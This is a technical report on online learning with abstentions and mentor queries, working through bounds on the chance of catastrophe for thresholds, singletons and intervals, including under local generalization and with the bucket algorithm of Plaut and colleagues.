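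In the example of the panel of switches, allowing some mistakes can greatly reduce the number of abstentions. Sayedi and colleagues give a fast learner for such rules that keeps a list of the switches whose role is unknown. If no switch known to matter is on, the learner predicts an alarm when at least two unknown switches are on and abstains when exactly one is. A wrong prediction shows that at least two switches don't matter, and an abstention settles the role of one. With 20 switches, twice the number of mistakes plus the number of abstentions is therefore at most 20. If the learner may make up to ten mistakes, it abstains at most 20 times, compared with at least 184,756 times if it may make none. A more careful version makes at most six mistakes and abstains at most 30 times.

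### An unexpected exception

All of these guarantees assume that the class contains the correct rule, and this assumption is especially fragile for a learner that never allows itself a mistake. Suppose an engineer is sure that a component is safe under all conditions. The class then contains only the rule that always answers 0, and the learner never has to abstain. If the engineer admits that there may be one exception, the class must also include the singletons, which are the rules that answer 1 on exactly one input. On an infinite set of inputs, there is then no finite limit on the number of abstentions.

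Zhang and Chaudhuri use this kind of example to prove that if the labels may deviate from a rule on up to l inputs, a learner allowed fewer than l mistakes may have to abstain an unlimited number of times. This also holds for randomized learners. If the learner is allowed l or more mistakes, every finite class has a finite bound again. For 1,024 rules, one exception and two allowed mistakes, the bound is about 261 abstentions and mistakes combined.

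### When the learner does not find out that it was wrong

The trade-off also depends on when the learner sees labels. The KWIK model reveals a label only when the learner says "I don't know", while the model of Sayedi and colleagues also reveals it after a prediction. This makes no difference to a learner that is never wrong, because it gains no information from a label that confirms an answer it was already certain of. If mistakes are allowed, the extra labels matter because the learner can use them to find its mistakes.

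In *Online Learning with Abstentions*, Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017) study the opposite arrangement, where the learner sees the label only if it predicts. A learner that must never be wrong cannot make progress in this setting, because it predicts only when all the remaining rules agree, and the labels it sees therefore never eliminate a rule. An adversary can make it abstain forever by repeating one input on which those rules disagree.

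In the setting of Plaut and colleagues, the learner sees the right action only if it asks. The following argument, derived for this report, shows that permitting mistakes in this setting does not reduce the number of questions a deterministic learner must ask in the worst case. The adversary takes the longest run of disagreements and presents each of its inputs 2k + 1 times in a row, where k is the number of permitted mistakes. If the learner never asks about an input, it gives one of the two answers at least k + 1 times. The opposite label still fits everything the learner has seen, so those answers could all be wrong, exceeding the limit. The learner therefore has to ask at least once about every input in the run. For 1,024 thresholds, this means 1,023 questions, whatever the value of k.

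## Can a mentor prevent catastrophe if nothing links one input to another?

A learner that asks its mentor in every round is as safe as the mentor. Safety is harder when the number of queries must be sublinear. Suppose the mentor's action always has payoff 1 and the other action always has payoff 0, so the first mistake is fatal. The payoffs then don't link one input to another, because two inputs can be arbitrarily close and still require opposite actions. The learner can use only the class of rules and the mentor's answers.

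Whether that is enough depends on the class and on where the inputs come from. The calculations for thresholds and singletons below are new here, and the theorem on intervals comes from Plaut and colleagues.

### Thresholds with adversarial inputs

Take the random bisecting sequence again, and let the learner ask at most q questions in T rounds. A question makes the current round safe, but it doesn't help in the next round, where the label is a new coin flip. The learner doesn't even gain information it would otherwise lack, since the next midpoint reveals the previous label anyway. In every round without a question, it is therefore wrong with probability 1/2, whatever it has asked before. At least T − q rounds have no question, so

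- the expected number of mistakes, if the run continued after the first one, is at least (T − q)/2, and
- the chance of making no mistake is at most 2^−(T−q).

With 1,000 rounds and 900 questions, the learner makes at least 50 mistakes on average, and its chance of survival is below 1 in 10³⁰. Choosing carefully when to ask doesn't help, because all the midpoints are equally risky. In any round where it doesn't ask, it survives with probability 1/2. To have a 99% chance of surviving all the rounds, it must ask in every round in at least 98% of runs.

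On a finite grid, a learner that asks the mentor whenever the remaining rules disagree needs at most one question per point, so the number of questions is sublinear over a long enough run. With 32-bit inputs, however, that can mean up to about 4.3 billion questions.

### Singletons with adversarial inputs

Singletons have Littlestone dimension 1, so a learner that sees every label makes at most one mistake. That mistake can still be almost certain.

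The adversary presents T different inputs and picks one uniformly at random to have the label 1, while the rest have the label 0. As long as the mentor's answers are all 0, a deterministic learner's behaviour doesn't depend on which input is the exception, so we can work out in advance which inputs, at most q, it will ask about. It has to guess on every other input. Answering 0 is a catastrophic mistake if the input is the exception, and answering 1 is a catastrophic mistake if it isn't. The first time the learner guesses 1, it can be right for only one position of the exception, and if the exception comes later, the learner has already made a catastrophic mistake.

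The learner thus survives for at most q + 1 of the T possible positions, so its chance of survival is at most (q + 1)/T. The same limit applies to a randomized learner, because it chooses at random among deterministic ones. With a million rounds and 1,000 questions, the chance of survival is at most about 0.1%.

This problem is easy by the usual standards of online learning, because a learner that always answers 0 makes exactly one mistake in a million rounds. Showing the learner the correct label after every round would not help it avoid that mistake, since a 0 on one input gives no information about which of the remaining inputs is the exception. The same singleton pattern forces a learner that is never wrong to abstain so often.

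### Thresholds with random inputs

If the inputs are independent and uniformly random, thresholds become safe. The learner asks the mentor exactly when a new input falls between the highest known 0 and the lowest known 1, so it never makes a mistake. When the threshold is random too, the expected number of requests in a million rounds is about 27, and it is hardly higher for the worst threshold.

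To count the questions, fix any threshold and look at the first t inputs. The newest one needs a question only if no earlier input lies between it and the threshold. It must then be the closest input to the threshold on its own side, and at most two of the t inputs can be closest on their sides. Since each input is equally likely to be the newest, the probability of a question in round t is at most 2/t. Over T rounds, the expected number of questions is at most

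1 + 2(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) ≈ 2 ln T + 0.15.

This is about 27.8 for a million rounds and 41.6 for a billion. The argument works for every threshold and for any fixed distribution of inputs.

These figures are averages, and a mentor may insist on a hard limit on the number of questions. Plaut and colleagues prove that such a limit makes no difference to whether subconstant regret is achievable. If a learner asks g questions on average over T rounds, it can stop after √(gT) questions, which is still sublinear in T. Markov's inequality, which bounds how often a quantity can far exceed its average, implies that the learner reaches this limit with probability at most √(g/T). For 28 expected questions in a million rounds, the limit is about 5,300 questions, and the learner reaches it in at most about 0.5% of runs.

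Smoothed inputs are also manageable for thresholds, although they require more questions. Choose a small length c. Each question about an input at least c away from both ends of the gap shortens the gap by at least c, so there are at most 1/c such questions. An input lands within c of an end with a probability of at most 2c/σ per round. The expected total is therefore at most 1/c + 2cT/σ, and the best choice of c makes this √(8T/σ). For σ = 0.1 and a million rounds, the learner needs fewer than 9,000 questions and makes no mistakes. (This bound is also new here.)

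### Intervals with random inputs

Random inputs do not make every class of finite VC dimension safe in this way. Intervals, which have VC dimension 2, are a counterexample, as Plaut and colleagues prove in Theorem E.3 of the August 2025 version of their paper on asking for help. (They cite it as Theorem E.2 in their later paper on irreversible dynamics.) The inputs are independent and uniform on the line from 0 to 1, and the mentor follows an interval rule. For any learner that makes a sublinear number of queries, there are intervals for which the probability of catastrophe goes to 1 as T grows, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

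Regret here is the difference between the mentor's chance of survival and the learner's. Since the mentor always survives, regret equals the learner's probability of catastrophe.

The proof begins by cutting the line into f equal sections and picking one at random. The mentor answers 1 inside this section and 0 everywhere else. There should be many more sections than questions but many fewer than rounds. If q is the limit on questions and T is the number of rounds, the proof uses f = √((q + 1)T), which lies between q and T when q is sublinear in T.

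**The questions probably miss the section.** As long as every answer is 0, the learner knows only that the chosen section is not one of those it has asked about. If it asks about k different sections, the probability that all k questions miss is

(f − 1)/f × (f − 2)/(f − 1) × … × (f − k)/(f − k + 1) = (f − k)/f.

The learner may also ask about a section it has already ruled out, which only makes a miss more likely. The probability of missing is therefore at least 1 − q/f. The printed proof mistakenly has "at most" instead of "at least" at this step, but the rest of the proof uses the correct inequality, so the theorem is unaffected.

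**The section probably receives an input.** On average, T/f inputs fall into it. The proof bounds the probability that none does by e^(−T/(16f)).

The learner then probably makes a mistake. If it answers 0 in all the sections it hasn't asked about, it is wrong in the chosen one. If it answers 1 in any of them, it is right only if it happened to pick the chosen section, and the probability of that is at most 1/(f − q).

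Together, these steps give a probability of catastrophe of at least

(1 − 1/(f − q)) × (1 − q/f − e^(−T/(16f))).

With a million rounds, 1,000 questions and 10,000 sections, the questions cover at most a tenth of the sections, and the chosen section receives about 100 inputs on average. The formula then gives a probability of about 0.90. When q is sublinear in T, the proof's choice of f makes q/f and f/T both go to zero as T grows, so the bound goes to 1.

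The true risk in this example is higher still, because the adversary can pick a narrower section. The counting argument for singletons also works for sections and limits the chance of survival to (q + 1)/f + e^(−T/f). With about 145,000 sections, this is 0.8%, so the probability of catastrophe is at least 99.2%. (This sharper calculation is new here.)

### Why intervals fail where thresholds succeed

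For a threshold learner, a mentor's answer of 0 means that every lower input is also labeled 0, and an answer of 1 means that every higher input is also labeled 1. For an interval learner, an answer of 0 determines the label of that input only, because a short enough interval still fits between any two inputs already labeled 0. Until the learner sees its first 1, the rules consistent with the mentor's answers disagree on every new input, so a learner that must never be wrong has to ask every time.

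The star number, the length of the longest singleton pattern, is 2 for thresholds and infinite for intervals. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* cites Steve Hanneke's result that learners that must never be wrong on independent random inputs can keep their abstentions sublinear under every distribution exactly when the star number s is finite. They then need at most about s log T abstentions. Theorem E.3 shows that accepting some risk of a mistake doesn't help for intervals, because a learner with sublinear queries cannot guarantee even a 1% chance of survival on long runs.

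True singletons are harmless on uniform inputs because a learner can safely answer 0 every time. The sections in the proof act as widened singletons, wide enough that random inputs land in them but narrow enough that the learner's questions miss them. For a given number of sections, the rules used in the proof have Littlestone dimension 1, so even random inputs and a limit of one mistake together do not make the learner safe.

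All the difficulty is in finding the first 1. After that, the learner only has to locate the two ends of the interval, and each end behaves like a threshold. By the same reasoning as for thresholds, the probability of a question in round t is at most 4/t, which adds up to fewer than 58 questions on average over a million rounds. If the interval covers at least 1% of the line, a learner that asks in every round until it sees a 1 needs at most 100 questions on average to find one. In total, it asks fewer than 160 questions on average and makes no mistakes. A designer who can rule out very short intervals can therefore use a mentor safely, but the class itself includes them.

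### Random inputs with adversarial insertions

In practice, most inputs may be routine while a few come from an unexpected source. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* models this as a stream of independent random inputs into which an adversary can insert any number of others. The adversary decides whether to insert an input before seeing that round's random draw, and the labels always follow the correct rule. The learner may abstain. It sees the label after every round but isn't told which inputs the adversary inserted. It is penalized for mistakes on any input, but for abstentions only on the random ones.

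One motivation is medical diagnosis, where a doctor should decline to diagnose an unfamiliar set of symptoms but not turn away ordinary patients. Another is a self-driving car that hands over to the driver in weather it was not trained for.

For thresholds, a learner that abstains whenever the remaining rules disagree makes no mistakes. It abstains on at most about 2 ln T random inputs in expectation, however many inputs the adversary inserts. Inserted inputs can only narrow the range on which the rules disagree, since each one comes with a correct label.

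This result is consistent with the earlier one, in which a learner with 900 questions in 1,000 rounds was almost certain to die, because here abstentions on inserted inputs carry no penalty. If the adversary inserts the midpoint of the current gap in half of a million rounds, the learner abstains in all 500,000 of them. If each abstention sends the input to a mentor, the mentor has to answer 500,000 questions.

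For a single interval, *Adversarial Resilience* suggests a less cautious learner. If the nearest known inputs on both sides have the same label, it predicts that label, and otherwise it abstains. The expected number of random inputs on which it abstains grows only like log T. It can be wrong only once, when an input from the interval first appears between two inputs labeled 0, but in the setting of Theorem E.3 one mistake is enough to cause catastrophe.

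#### When the learner knows the distribution

If some mistakes are allowed, a learner that knows the distribution of the random inputs can handle every class of finite VC dimension d in this model. The first such learner, in *Adversarial Resilience*, makes at most d² log T mistakes and abstains on at most 6d random inputs in expectation. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reduces these bounds to order d log T mistakes and at most two abstentions.

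Their learner measures how much remains undecided. Let ρₖ be the probability that the rules in the version space shatter k fresh random inputs. The learner combines these probabilities into one number,

Θ = 1 + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + βᵈρ_d,

where β is a positive number that the designer chooses. When an input arrives, the learner works out what Θ would become under each of the two labels. If both values exceed three quarters of the current Θ, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value.

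When the learner makes a mistake, the label with the smaller value was correct, so Θ drops by at least a quarter. Since Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ and never falls below 1, the learner makes at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes. It rarely abstains on a random input, because both values can stay high only if the input extends unusually many shattered sets, which happens with probability at most 2/β per round. With β = T = 1,000,000, the learner makes at most 48 mistakes for thresholds and 96 for intervals, and for either class it abstains on at most two random inputs on average.

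For thresholds with uniform random inputs, ρ₁ is the length of the gap, so Θ is 1 plus a million times that length. The learner abstains only when the gap is shorter than one millionth. If the adversary inserts only midpoints, the learner guesses wrong 20 times and abstains from then on. It makes these mistakes because it avoids abstaining on random inputs. The more cautious threshold learner makes no mistakes but abstains on about 28 random inputs.

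Blanchard and colleagues describe an application where this is a sensible trade. A processor can predict which way a program will branch and start working ahead, or it can wait until the condition is known. A wrong prediction wastes some computation, and waiting gives up a possible speed-up. Since a wrong prediction does no lasting harm, dozens of them are acceptable.

The method offers no protection if mistakes are fatal. A smaller β allows fewer mistakes, but for d = 1 the formula guarantees less than one mistake only if β is below 1/3, and the limit on abstentions is then more than six times the number of rounds. In Theorem E.3, the learner fails even if it knows that the inputs are uniform.

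#### When the learner does not know the distribution

A learner that doesn't know the distribution can't tell whether an odd input was inserted by the adversary or is a rare random draw. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first learner with sublinear error for every class of finite VC dimension, assuming the adversary fixes its insertions in advance. Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off under the same assumption. For any α in [0, 1), a learner can keep its mistakes to order T^α and its expected abstentions on random inputs to order dT^(1−α). Balancing the two gives a total of order √(dT).

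*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) shows that a total of order √T is unavoidable even for a class of VC dimension 1. Each rule in this class outputs 1 on one root-to-leaf path of a tree and 0 everywhere else. The inputs come in about √T blocks, each covering the many branches below one point on the path. Only one branch in each block is on the path, so a prediction is wrong with probability about 1/√T.

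Only one of the blocks comes from the true random distribution, and the learner can't tell which, so each abstention also adds about 1/√T to its expected loss. Over T rounds, the total expected loss is about √T whatever the learner does.

Limiting abstentions makes the safety problem worse. Blanchard and colleagues prove that if a learner may abstain on at most A random inputs on average over T rounds, some class of VC dimension 1 leads to at least T/(1,024A) expected mistakes, as long as A is at most T/32. For a million rounds, this lower bound is about one mistake when A = 1,000 and nearly ten when A = 100. If A is sublinear in T, the bound grows without limit as T increases.

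Blanchard and colleagues also show that hiding the label after an abstention hardly changes the trade-off when the adversary fixes its insertions in advance. A mentor, by contrast, reveals the label only when the learner asks. Their learner for hidden labels narrows its version space only after a mistake, which doesn't help if the mistake has ended the run or if the learner isn't told about it.

### What if one action is known to be safe?

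In all the impossible cases above, each action is fatal on some inputs. Many real systems have an action that their designers consider safe everywhere, such as shutting down a machine. If the learner knows such an action, it can take it whenever it is unsure and never cause a catastrophe, even without a mentor, so the impossibility results no longer apply. Plaut and colleagues note that some earlier work makes assumptions of this kind. In some papers the learner knows exactly which actions cause catastrophe, while in others it knows a fully safe policy and the environment resets periodically.

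A learner with a safe action may avoid catastrophe and still be useless. Suppose a machine must shut down when a reading falls inside an unknown interval, and an unnecessary shutdown costs only money. The readings are uniformly random, and the learner may ask the mentor 1,000 questions in a million rounds. We want the learner to survive with at least 99% probability, whichever interval is correct.

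Now suppose the line is divided into 10,000 sections. Keeping the machine running in a section where the learner has never asked the mentor is catastrophic if the interval is that section. The learner can therefore take this risk in only 100 sections on average. It can ask about at most another 1,000, and in the rest it must shut the machine down every time. If the interval is empty, the learner shuts the machine down unnecessarily in more than 800,000 of the million rounds. This calculation is new to this report. For a threshold, by contrast, the learner could ask its 28 or so questions and never shut the machine down unnecessarily.

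The learner also needs a way to learn when the safe action was unnecessary. Otherwise it can't learn when to stop taking that action, just as a learner that avoids every mistake by abstaining can't learn when to predict in the setting of Cortes and colleagues, where abstaining typically incurs a smaller loss than a mistake but hides the label.

In practice, the safe action is often a request for help. Cortes and colleagues mention a doctor who orders more laboratory tests and a car that returns control to its driver. Handing over control is safe only if the driver is ready to take it, so each handover uses supervision, just as a question to the mentor does.

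### What if the mentor can supervise every round?

The requirement that queries be sublinear excludes some reasonable systems. If an operation takes hours and a surgeon is in the room anyway, the learner may as well ask about every decision. Plaut and colleagues' own motivating examples are a doctor who oversees AI surgeons and a backup driver in an autonomous vehicle. None of the results above shows that constant supervision is unsafe.

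But a learner that asks often can still be much less likely to survive than one that asks every round. The next table gives upper limits on the chance of survival when the learner asks in a fixed share p of a million rounds. For singletons, the limit is about p. For intervals, with the most dangerous number of sections, it is p(1 + ln(1/p)), which is also a new result in this report.

| Share of rounds with a question | Singletons, adversarial inputs | Intervals, uniform random inputs |
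|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 1% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 85% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.5% |

For thresholds with adversarial inputs, the chance of survival is practically zero in every row. Even with uniform random inputs, a learner for intervals must ask the mentor in about 86% of rounds before the formula allows a 99% chance of survival. A system that halves its mentor's workload is therefore much less safe, unless its designer knows something about the task beyond the class of rules.

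Whether constant supervision is practical depends mostly on the number of decisions. If each answer takes ten seconds, answering a million questions takes about 2,800 hours, while answering the 28 needed to learn a threshold on random inputs takes less than five minutes. Plaut and colleagues also point out that a mentor may not always be available. A learner that relies on constant supervision cannot continue safely when the mentor is away unless it has a safe action to fall back on.

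## How does assuming that similar inputs carry similar risk make thresholds safe?

In the impossible cases so far, a mistake could be fatal anywhere on the line, even right next to an input where the same action was safe. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by assuming *local generalization*, which means that copying the mentor's action from a nearby input is almost as safe as taking the mentor's action on the current one. For thresholds, this limits the harm of a mistake near the cut, where the bisecting adversary forces most mistakes.

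### The assumption

Local generalization requires a number L > 0 such that, for every two inputs x and x′ and every round t,

|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

Here m(x) is the action the mentor takes on input x, and μₜ(x, y) is the payoff of action y on that input in round t. The learner gets μₜ(x, m(x)) if it does what the mentor would do on x, and μₜ(x, m(x′)) if it instead copies what the mentor did on x′. The right-hand side is L times the distance between the two inputs, so L limits how fast the risk of copying can grow with distance.

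Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If it is safe to ignore a 3 mm spot, it is probably also safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location. If L were 0.2 per millimetre (a made-up value), copying the decision from one spot to the other would lower the chance of survival by at most 2 percentage points.

When the mentor takes the same action on both inputs, the left-hand side is 0 and the assumption holds trivially, so it matters only for pairs on which the mentor acts differently. If the mentor switches actions at a threshold θ, then for any input x, the mentor takes the other action on inputs arbitrarily close to θ on the opposite side. The wrong action on x therefore raises the risk by at most L|x − θ|. With L = 1 and a threshold at 0.7, a mistake at 0.9 raises the risk by at most 0.2, and a mistake at 0.701 by at most 0.001.

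Assuming that similar inputs carry similar risk rules out the previous section's payoff, which made every mistake fatal. For two inputs on either side of the threshold, the left-hand side of the inequality is 1 however close they are, while the right-hand side shrinks to 0 as they get closer, so no value of L satisfies the inequality for every such pair.

On a finite grid, the assumption always holds for some value of L. If neighbouring points are 1/1,024 apart, L = 1,024 allows every mistake to be fatal. The assumption therefore rules out little unless L is small compared with the reciprocal of the spacing between points.

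The adversary may change the payoffs each round in response to what the learner has done, as long as the same L holds throughout.

### When is the assumption reasonable?

A more familiar assumption is *Lipschitz continuity*, under which the payoff of any fixed action differs between two inputs by at most L times the distance between them. Plaut and colleagues prove that this implies local generalization with constant 2L if the mentor always takes an action with the highest payoff.

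Suppose the learner copies an action to x from x′, an input at distance δ. The copied action's payoff on x is at most Lδ below its payoff on x′, where it is at least as good as any other action, including the one the mentor takes on x. The mentor's action has a payoff on x′ that is at most Lδ below its payoff on x. The learner's payoff on x is therefore at most 2Lδ below the mentor's.

An example made for this report shows that the factor of 2 is necessary in general. Let action 1 have payoff 0.9 + 0.2(x − 0.5) and action 0 have payoff 0.9 − 0.2(x − 0.5), so that an optimal mentor switches at 0.5. Each payoff changes at a rate of L = 0.2. At x = 0.6, which is 0.1 from the threshold, the payoffs are 0.92 and 0.88, so choosing the wrong action lowers the payoff by 0.04, or 2L times the distance. If the mentor's action always has payoff 1, however, the constant is L instead of 2L, because the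 copied action has payoff 1 on x′ and therefore at least 1 − Lδ on x.

If the mentor is not optimal, Lipschitz continuity of the payoffs doesn't guarantee local generalization. Suppose action 1 always has payoff 1 and action 0 always has payoff 0.5, but the mentor takes action 0 for inputs below 0.5 and action 1 otherwise. The payoffs are Lipschitz continuous because they don't change with the input, yet copying action 0 across the threshold lowers the payoff by 0.5, however close the two inputs are. Local generalization doesn't imply Lipschitz continuity either. It holds trivially when the mentor takes the same action everywhere, even if the payoffs are discontinuous.

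If the mentor is optimal, the assumption of smooth payoffs fits a threshold where two risks balance. For example, a driver brakes when the car ahead gets too close, and braking slightly earlier or later makes little difference. The assumption doesn't fit the edge of a cliff, where a centimetre can determine whether the car falls.

In their later paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues consider such a jump, where the cancer risk rises abruptly for any spot over 3 mm. They reply that inputs can be any encoding of the situation, and that a better encoding would not treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as similar. This works if the designer knows about the jump or can measure something else that explains it. But if the jump is at the threshold the learner is trying to find, an encoding that separates the two sides already gives the threshold's location.

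### The bisecting adversary again

Local generalization makes the bisecting adversary nearly harmless, according to a calculation made for this report. If the learner asks the mentor in each of the first m rounds, each answer halves the interval that can contain the threshold, so its length falls to 2⁻ᵐ. One end of this interval is always the input the learner asked about most recently.

From then on, the learner stops asking. If an input lies outside the stretch, the learner already knows the label. If it lies inside, it is within 2⁻ᵐ of that last queried input, and the learner copies the mentor's answer from there. Each mistake costs at most L·2⁻ᵐ, so even T mistakes cost at most

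T × L × 2⁻ᵐ.

For a million rounds with L = 1 and m = 40, the total is less than one in a million.

This total also limits how far the learner's chance of survival can fall below the mentor's. If we replace the mentor's payoffs with the learner's one round at a time, each replacement lowers the product of the payoffs by at most that round's loss, because all the other payoffs are at most 1. Plaut and colleagues prove the same inequality by induction.

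The bound holds whatever inputs the adversary chooses after round 40. If the adversary keeps bisecting, the harm is even smaller. The midpoint in round t is within 2⁻ᵗ of the threshold, so the largest possible loss halves every round, and the total loss after round 40 is less than one trillionth. On the random bisecting sequence, the learner is still wrong in about half of those rounds, or roughly 500,000 times.

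A mistake can be serious only if the input is far from every input on which the mentor is known to have taken the action the learner takes. The learner can ask the mentor about such inputs, and each answer leaves fewer of them. The adversary can therefore force many minor mistakes or a few serious ones, but not many serious ones.

The learner has to decide when to ask based on where the input lies. Asking only in the first 40 rounds can fail, because an adversary could present the same input 40 times and then start bisecting.

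### Why one question per stretch is not enough

The simplest rule of this kind divides the line from 0 to 1 into g equal intervals. The learner asks once in each interval and copies that answer for every later input there. A mistake adds at most L/g to the risk.

But the adversary can choose every input from the stretch that contains the threshold. Suppose the threshold is just above the lower end of that stretch. The first input is at the lower end, so the mentor answers 0. All later inputs are near the upper end, where the correct answer is 1. The learner answers 0 on each of these and can lose about L/g each time.

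With a million rounds, L = 1 and g = 31,623 stretches, each mistake carries a risk of only about 0.003%, but the losses add up to about 32 and the chance of survival is about 2 in 10¹⁴. The total loss TL/g approaches zero only if g grows faster than T, and then the adversary could make the learner ask in every round.

### The bucket algorithm

Plaut and colleagues solve this by letting the learner ask again in stretches it uses often. Their algorithm works for inputs on a line. It keeps a set of intervals called *buckets* and counts how often it has used each one. The designer chooses a number g, and the learner handles each input as follows:

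1. If no bucket contains the input, it creates one of length 1/g that does.
2. If the bucket contains no input that the learner has asked about, it asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action.
3. If the bucket contains such an input and the learner has used the bucket fewer than T/g times, it copies the mentor's action from that input.
4. If the learner has already used the bucket T/g times, it splits the bucket in half, sets both new counts to zero and goes back to step 2 with the half that contains the current input.

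The learner needs to know the number of rounds T, but not L or the class of rules. It keeps all earlier answers when it splits a bucket, so it has to ask again only in a half that contains none of them.

In the example where the simpler rule failed, with a million rounds and g = 31,623, the learner splits the bucket after about 32 uses. The next input near the upper end falls in the upper half, where the learner has never asked, so it asks and learns that the answer there is 1. By then it has made about 31 mistakes, with a total loss of at most about 0.001.

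The bisecting adversary fares even worse. The first 14 midpoints are so far apart that each falls in a different bucket, and the learner asks about all of them. Later midpoints crowd around the threshold, and the learner rarely needs to ask again. For a typical threshold, it asks about 20 questions in a million rounds, and all its mistakes together cost less than 0.0001. (These figures are also new here.)

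### Why both totals stay small

The learner asks at most one question per bucket, so the number of questions is at most the number of buckets. Let D be the distance between the lowest and the highest input. Covering this range takes at most gD + 2 buckets of length 1/g. Each split requires T/g uses of one bucket, and there are T rounds, so the learner makes at most g splits, which create at most 2g more buckets. The total is at most (D + 2)g + 2, which Plaut and colleagues simplify to (D + 4)g.

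The harm from mistakes depends on how often the mentor's action changes along the line. Plaut and colleagues define a *segment* as a stretch on which the mentor always takes the same action, and let K be the number of segments. A threshold has at most two segments, one where the mentor takes action 0 and one where the mentor takes action 1.

A mistake can happen only in a bucket that contains a boundary between two segments, because otherwise the copied answer is correct. For a threshold, there is only one boundary. The first bucket around it has length 1/g, so each mistake there costs at most L/g. The learner uses the bucket at most T/g times, which limits the total loss in it to

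T/g × L/g = LT/g².

After a split, the boundary lies in a bucket half as long, which the learner again uses at most T/g times, so the total loss there is at most half as large. The next split halves it again, and so on. However many splits there are, the losses add up to less than

LT/g² × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2LT/g².

K segments have K − 1 boundaries, which Plaut and colleagues round up to K. They prove in Theorem D.2 that the learner's chance of survival is at most 2LKT/g² below the mentor's. The same bound applies to the sum of the losses. It holds for every sequence of inputs, without averaging, because the learner makes no random choices.

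This improves on the simpler rule because the denominator contains g² instead of g. The total loss therefore goes to zero if g grows faster than √T, and the number of questions is sublinear if g grows more slowly than T. Theorem D.3 sets g = Tᶜ for some c between 1/2 and 1, so regret is at most 2LK·T^(1−2c) and the number of questions grows like Tᶜ.

### How good are the guarantees?

The next table applies these bounds to thresholds, with L = 1 and inputs between 0 and 1. Regret is again the gap in the chance of survival, and the last column assumes a perfectly safe mentor.

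| Rounds | g | Regret at most | Questions at most | Chance of survival at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | T^0.75, or about 31,600 | 0.004 | 16% of rounds | 99.6% |
| 1 million | T^0.6, or about 4,000 | 0.25 | 2% of rounds | 75% |
| 1 trillion | T^0.75, or 1 billion | 0.000004 | 0.5% of rounds | 99.9996% |

Over the same million rounds, asking fewer questions lowers the guaranteed chance of survival from 99.6% to 75%. With g = T^0.6, the guaranteed chance reaches 99% only after about 10 trillion rounds.

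The bounds in the first row are looser than they need to be. A threshold has one boundary instead of two, which halves the limit on regret to 0.002. After a split, at least one half already contains an answered input, so each split leads to at most one new question. This reduces the limit on questions from 16% of rounds to about 6%. (The second improvement was derived for this report.)

The results also depend heavily on L. If L is 100 instead of 1, the limit on regret in the first row rises from 0.004 to 0.4. Getting it back to 0.004 with g = T^0.75 requires a run 10,000 times as long.

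The share of rounds with a question goes to zero, but the total number of questions can still reach 5 billion in the last row. At ten seconds per answer, a single mentor would need almost 1,600 years. These are worst-case limits, and the bisecting adversary causes far fewer questions, but a designer who cannot rule out worse sequences has to plan for the limits.

### Thresholds, singletons and intervals

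Thresholds on the continuous line have infinite Littlestone dimension, but under local generalization they can be learned safely on adversarial inputs with a sublinear number of questions. Plaut and colleagues conclude that the classes learnable in their setting are not exactly the ones learnable in standard online learning. The mistake bound still applies to the bucket algorithm, which can be wrong hundreds of thousands of times but keeps the total harm from those mistakes small.

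Singletons on the line become harmless too. The correct answer is 1 on a single input and 0 arbitrarily close to it, so answering 0 there costs nothing. A learner that always answers 0 is as safe as the mentor and never has to ask a question. Under local generalization, an exception confined to a single point cannot be dangerous. (This and the next calculation are new here.)

In the earlier interval example with 10,000 sections, a learner with 1,000 questions in a million rounds had about a 90% risk of catastrophe. With L = 1, the risk is far smaller even if the learner always answers 0 and never asks. About 100 inputs fall in the one section where the mentor answers 1. On average, they are a quarter of the section's length from its nearer end, so each mistake adds an average of at most 0.000025 to the risk. The total risk is therefore at most about 0.0025, or a quarter of a percent.

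A wide interval would be more dangerous to ignore than a narrow one, because its middle is far from either end, but it is also easy to find. The bucket algorithm handles both, even with adversarial inputs. An interval rule has at most three segments, so regret is at most 0.006 in the setting of the table's first row.

Limiting the number of segments resembles limiting VC dimension. The class of all rules with at most K segments has VC dimension K, because its rules can label any K inputs in every possible way but cannot alternate between 0 and 1 on K + 1 inputs. However, a low VC dimension does not guarantee few segments, because a class with only one rule has VC dimension 0 no matter how many times that rule switches between 0 and 1.

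With g = T^0.75, the upper bound on regret goes to zero as long as K grows more slowly than √T. If the mentor's answer can switch without such a limit, local generalization alone does not protect a learner that asks a sublinear number of questions.

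## Is similarity between inputs enough without a limit on the class?

Plaut and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 of their 2025 paper that local generalization is not enough if the mentor may follow any rule. Every learner that makes a sublinear number of queries has worst-case regret, again measured as the gap in the chance of survival, that goes to 1 as T grows. The mentor in the proof is perfectly safe, so for large T the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

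The inputs are independent and uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, which is about as benign as an input distribution can be. Even knowing L and the full sequence of inputs in advance doesn't help the learner.

### A row of tents

The proof divides the line into f equal sections and flips a fair coin for each one to decide which action is safe there. The safe action has payoff 1 throughout its section. At an input x in a section with midpoint m, the wrong action has payoff

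1 − L(1/(2f) − |x − m|).

The expression in brackets is the distance from x to the nearer end of its section. The risk of the wrong action is therefore 0 at both ends and rises to L/(2f) in the middle, so its graph is a row of triangles.

Local generalization holds with constant L because any input on which the mentor acts differently than on x lies in another section, so it is at least as far from x as the nearer end of x's section. Since both actions are harmless at the ends, the coin flip in one section doesn't restrict the flip in the next.

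A mentor's answer thus reveals the safe action in only one section, so the learner has to guess in any section where it has never asked.

In the earlier theorem on intervals, a single mistake was fatal, but here each mistake adds very little risk and the danger comes from making many of them.

### How many sections are most dangerous?

If there are few sections, the learner can ask for help once in each and copy the answers. Adding sections makes this harder but also lowers the tents, so each mistake does less harm. With T sections, as many as there are rounds, no mistake adds more than L/(2T) to the risk, so a learner that is wrong in every round still avoids catastrophe with a probability of at least about e^(−L/2), or 61% for L = 1.

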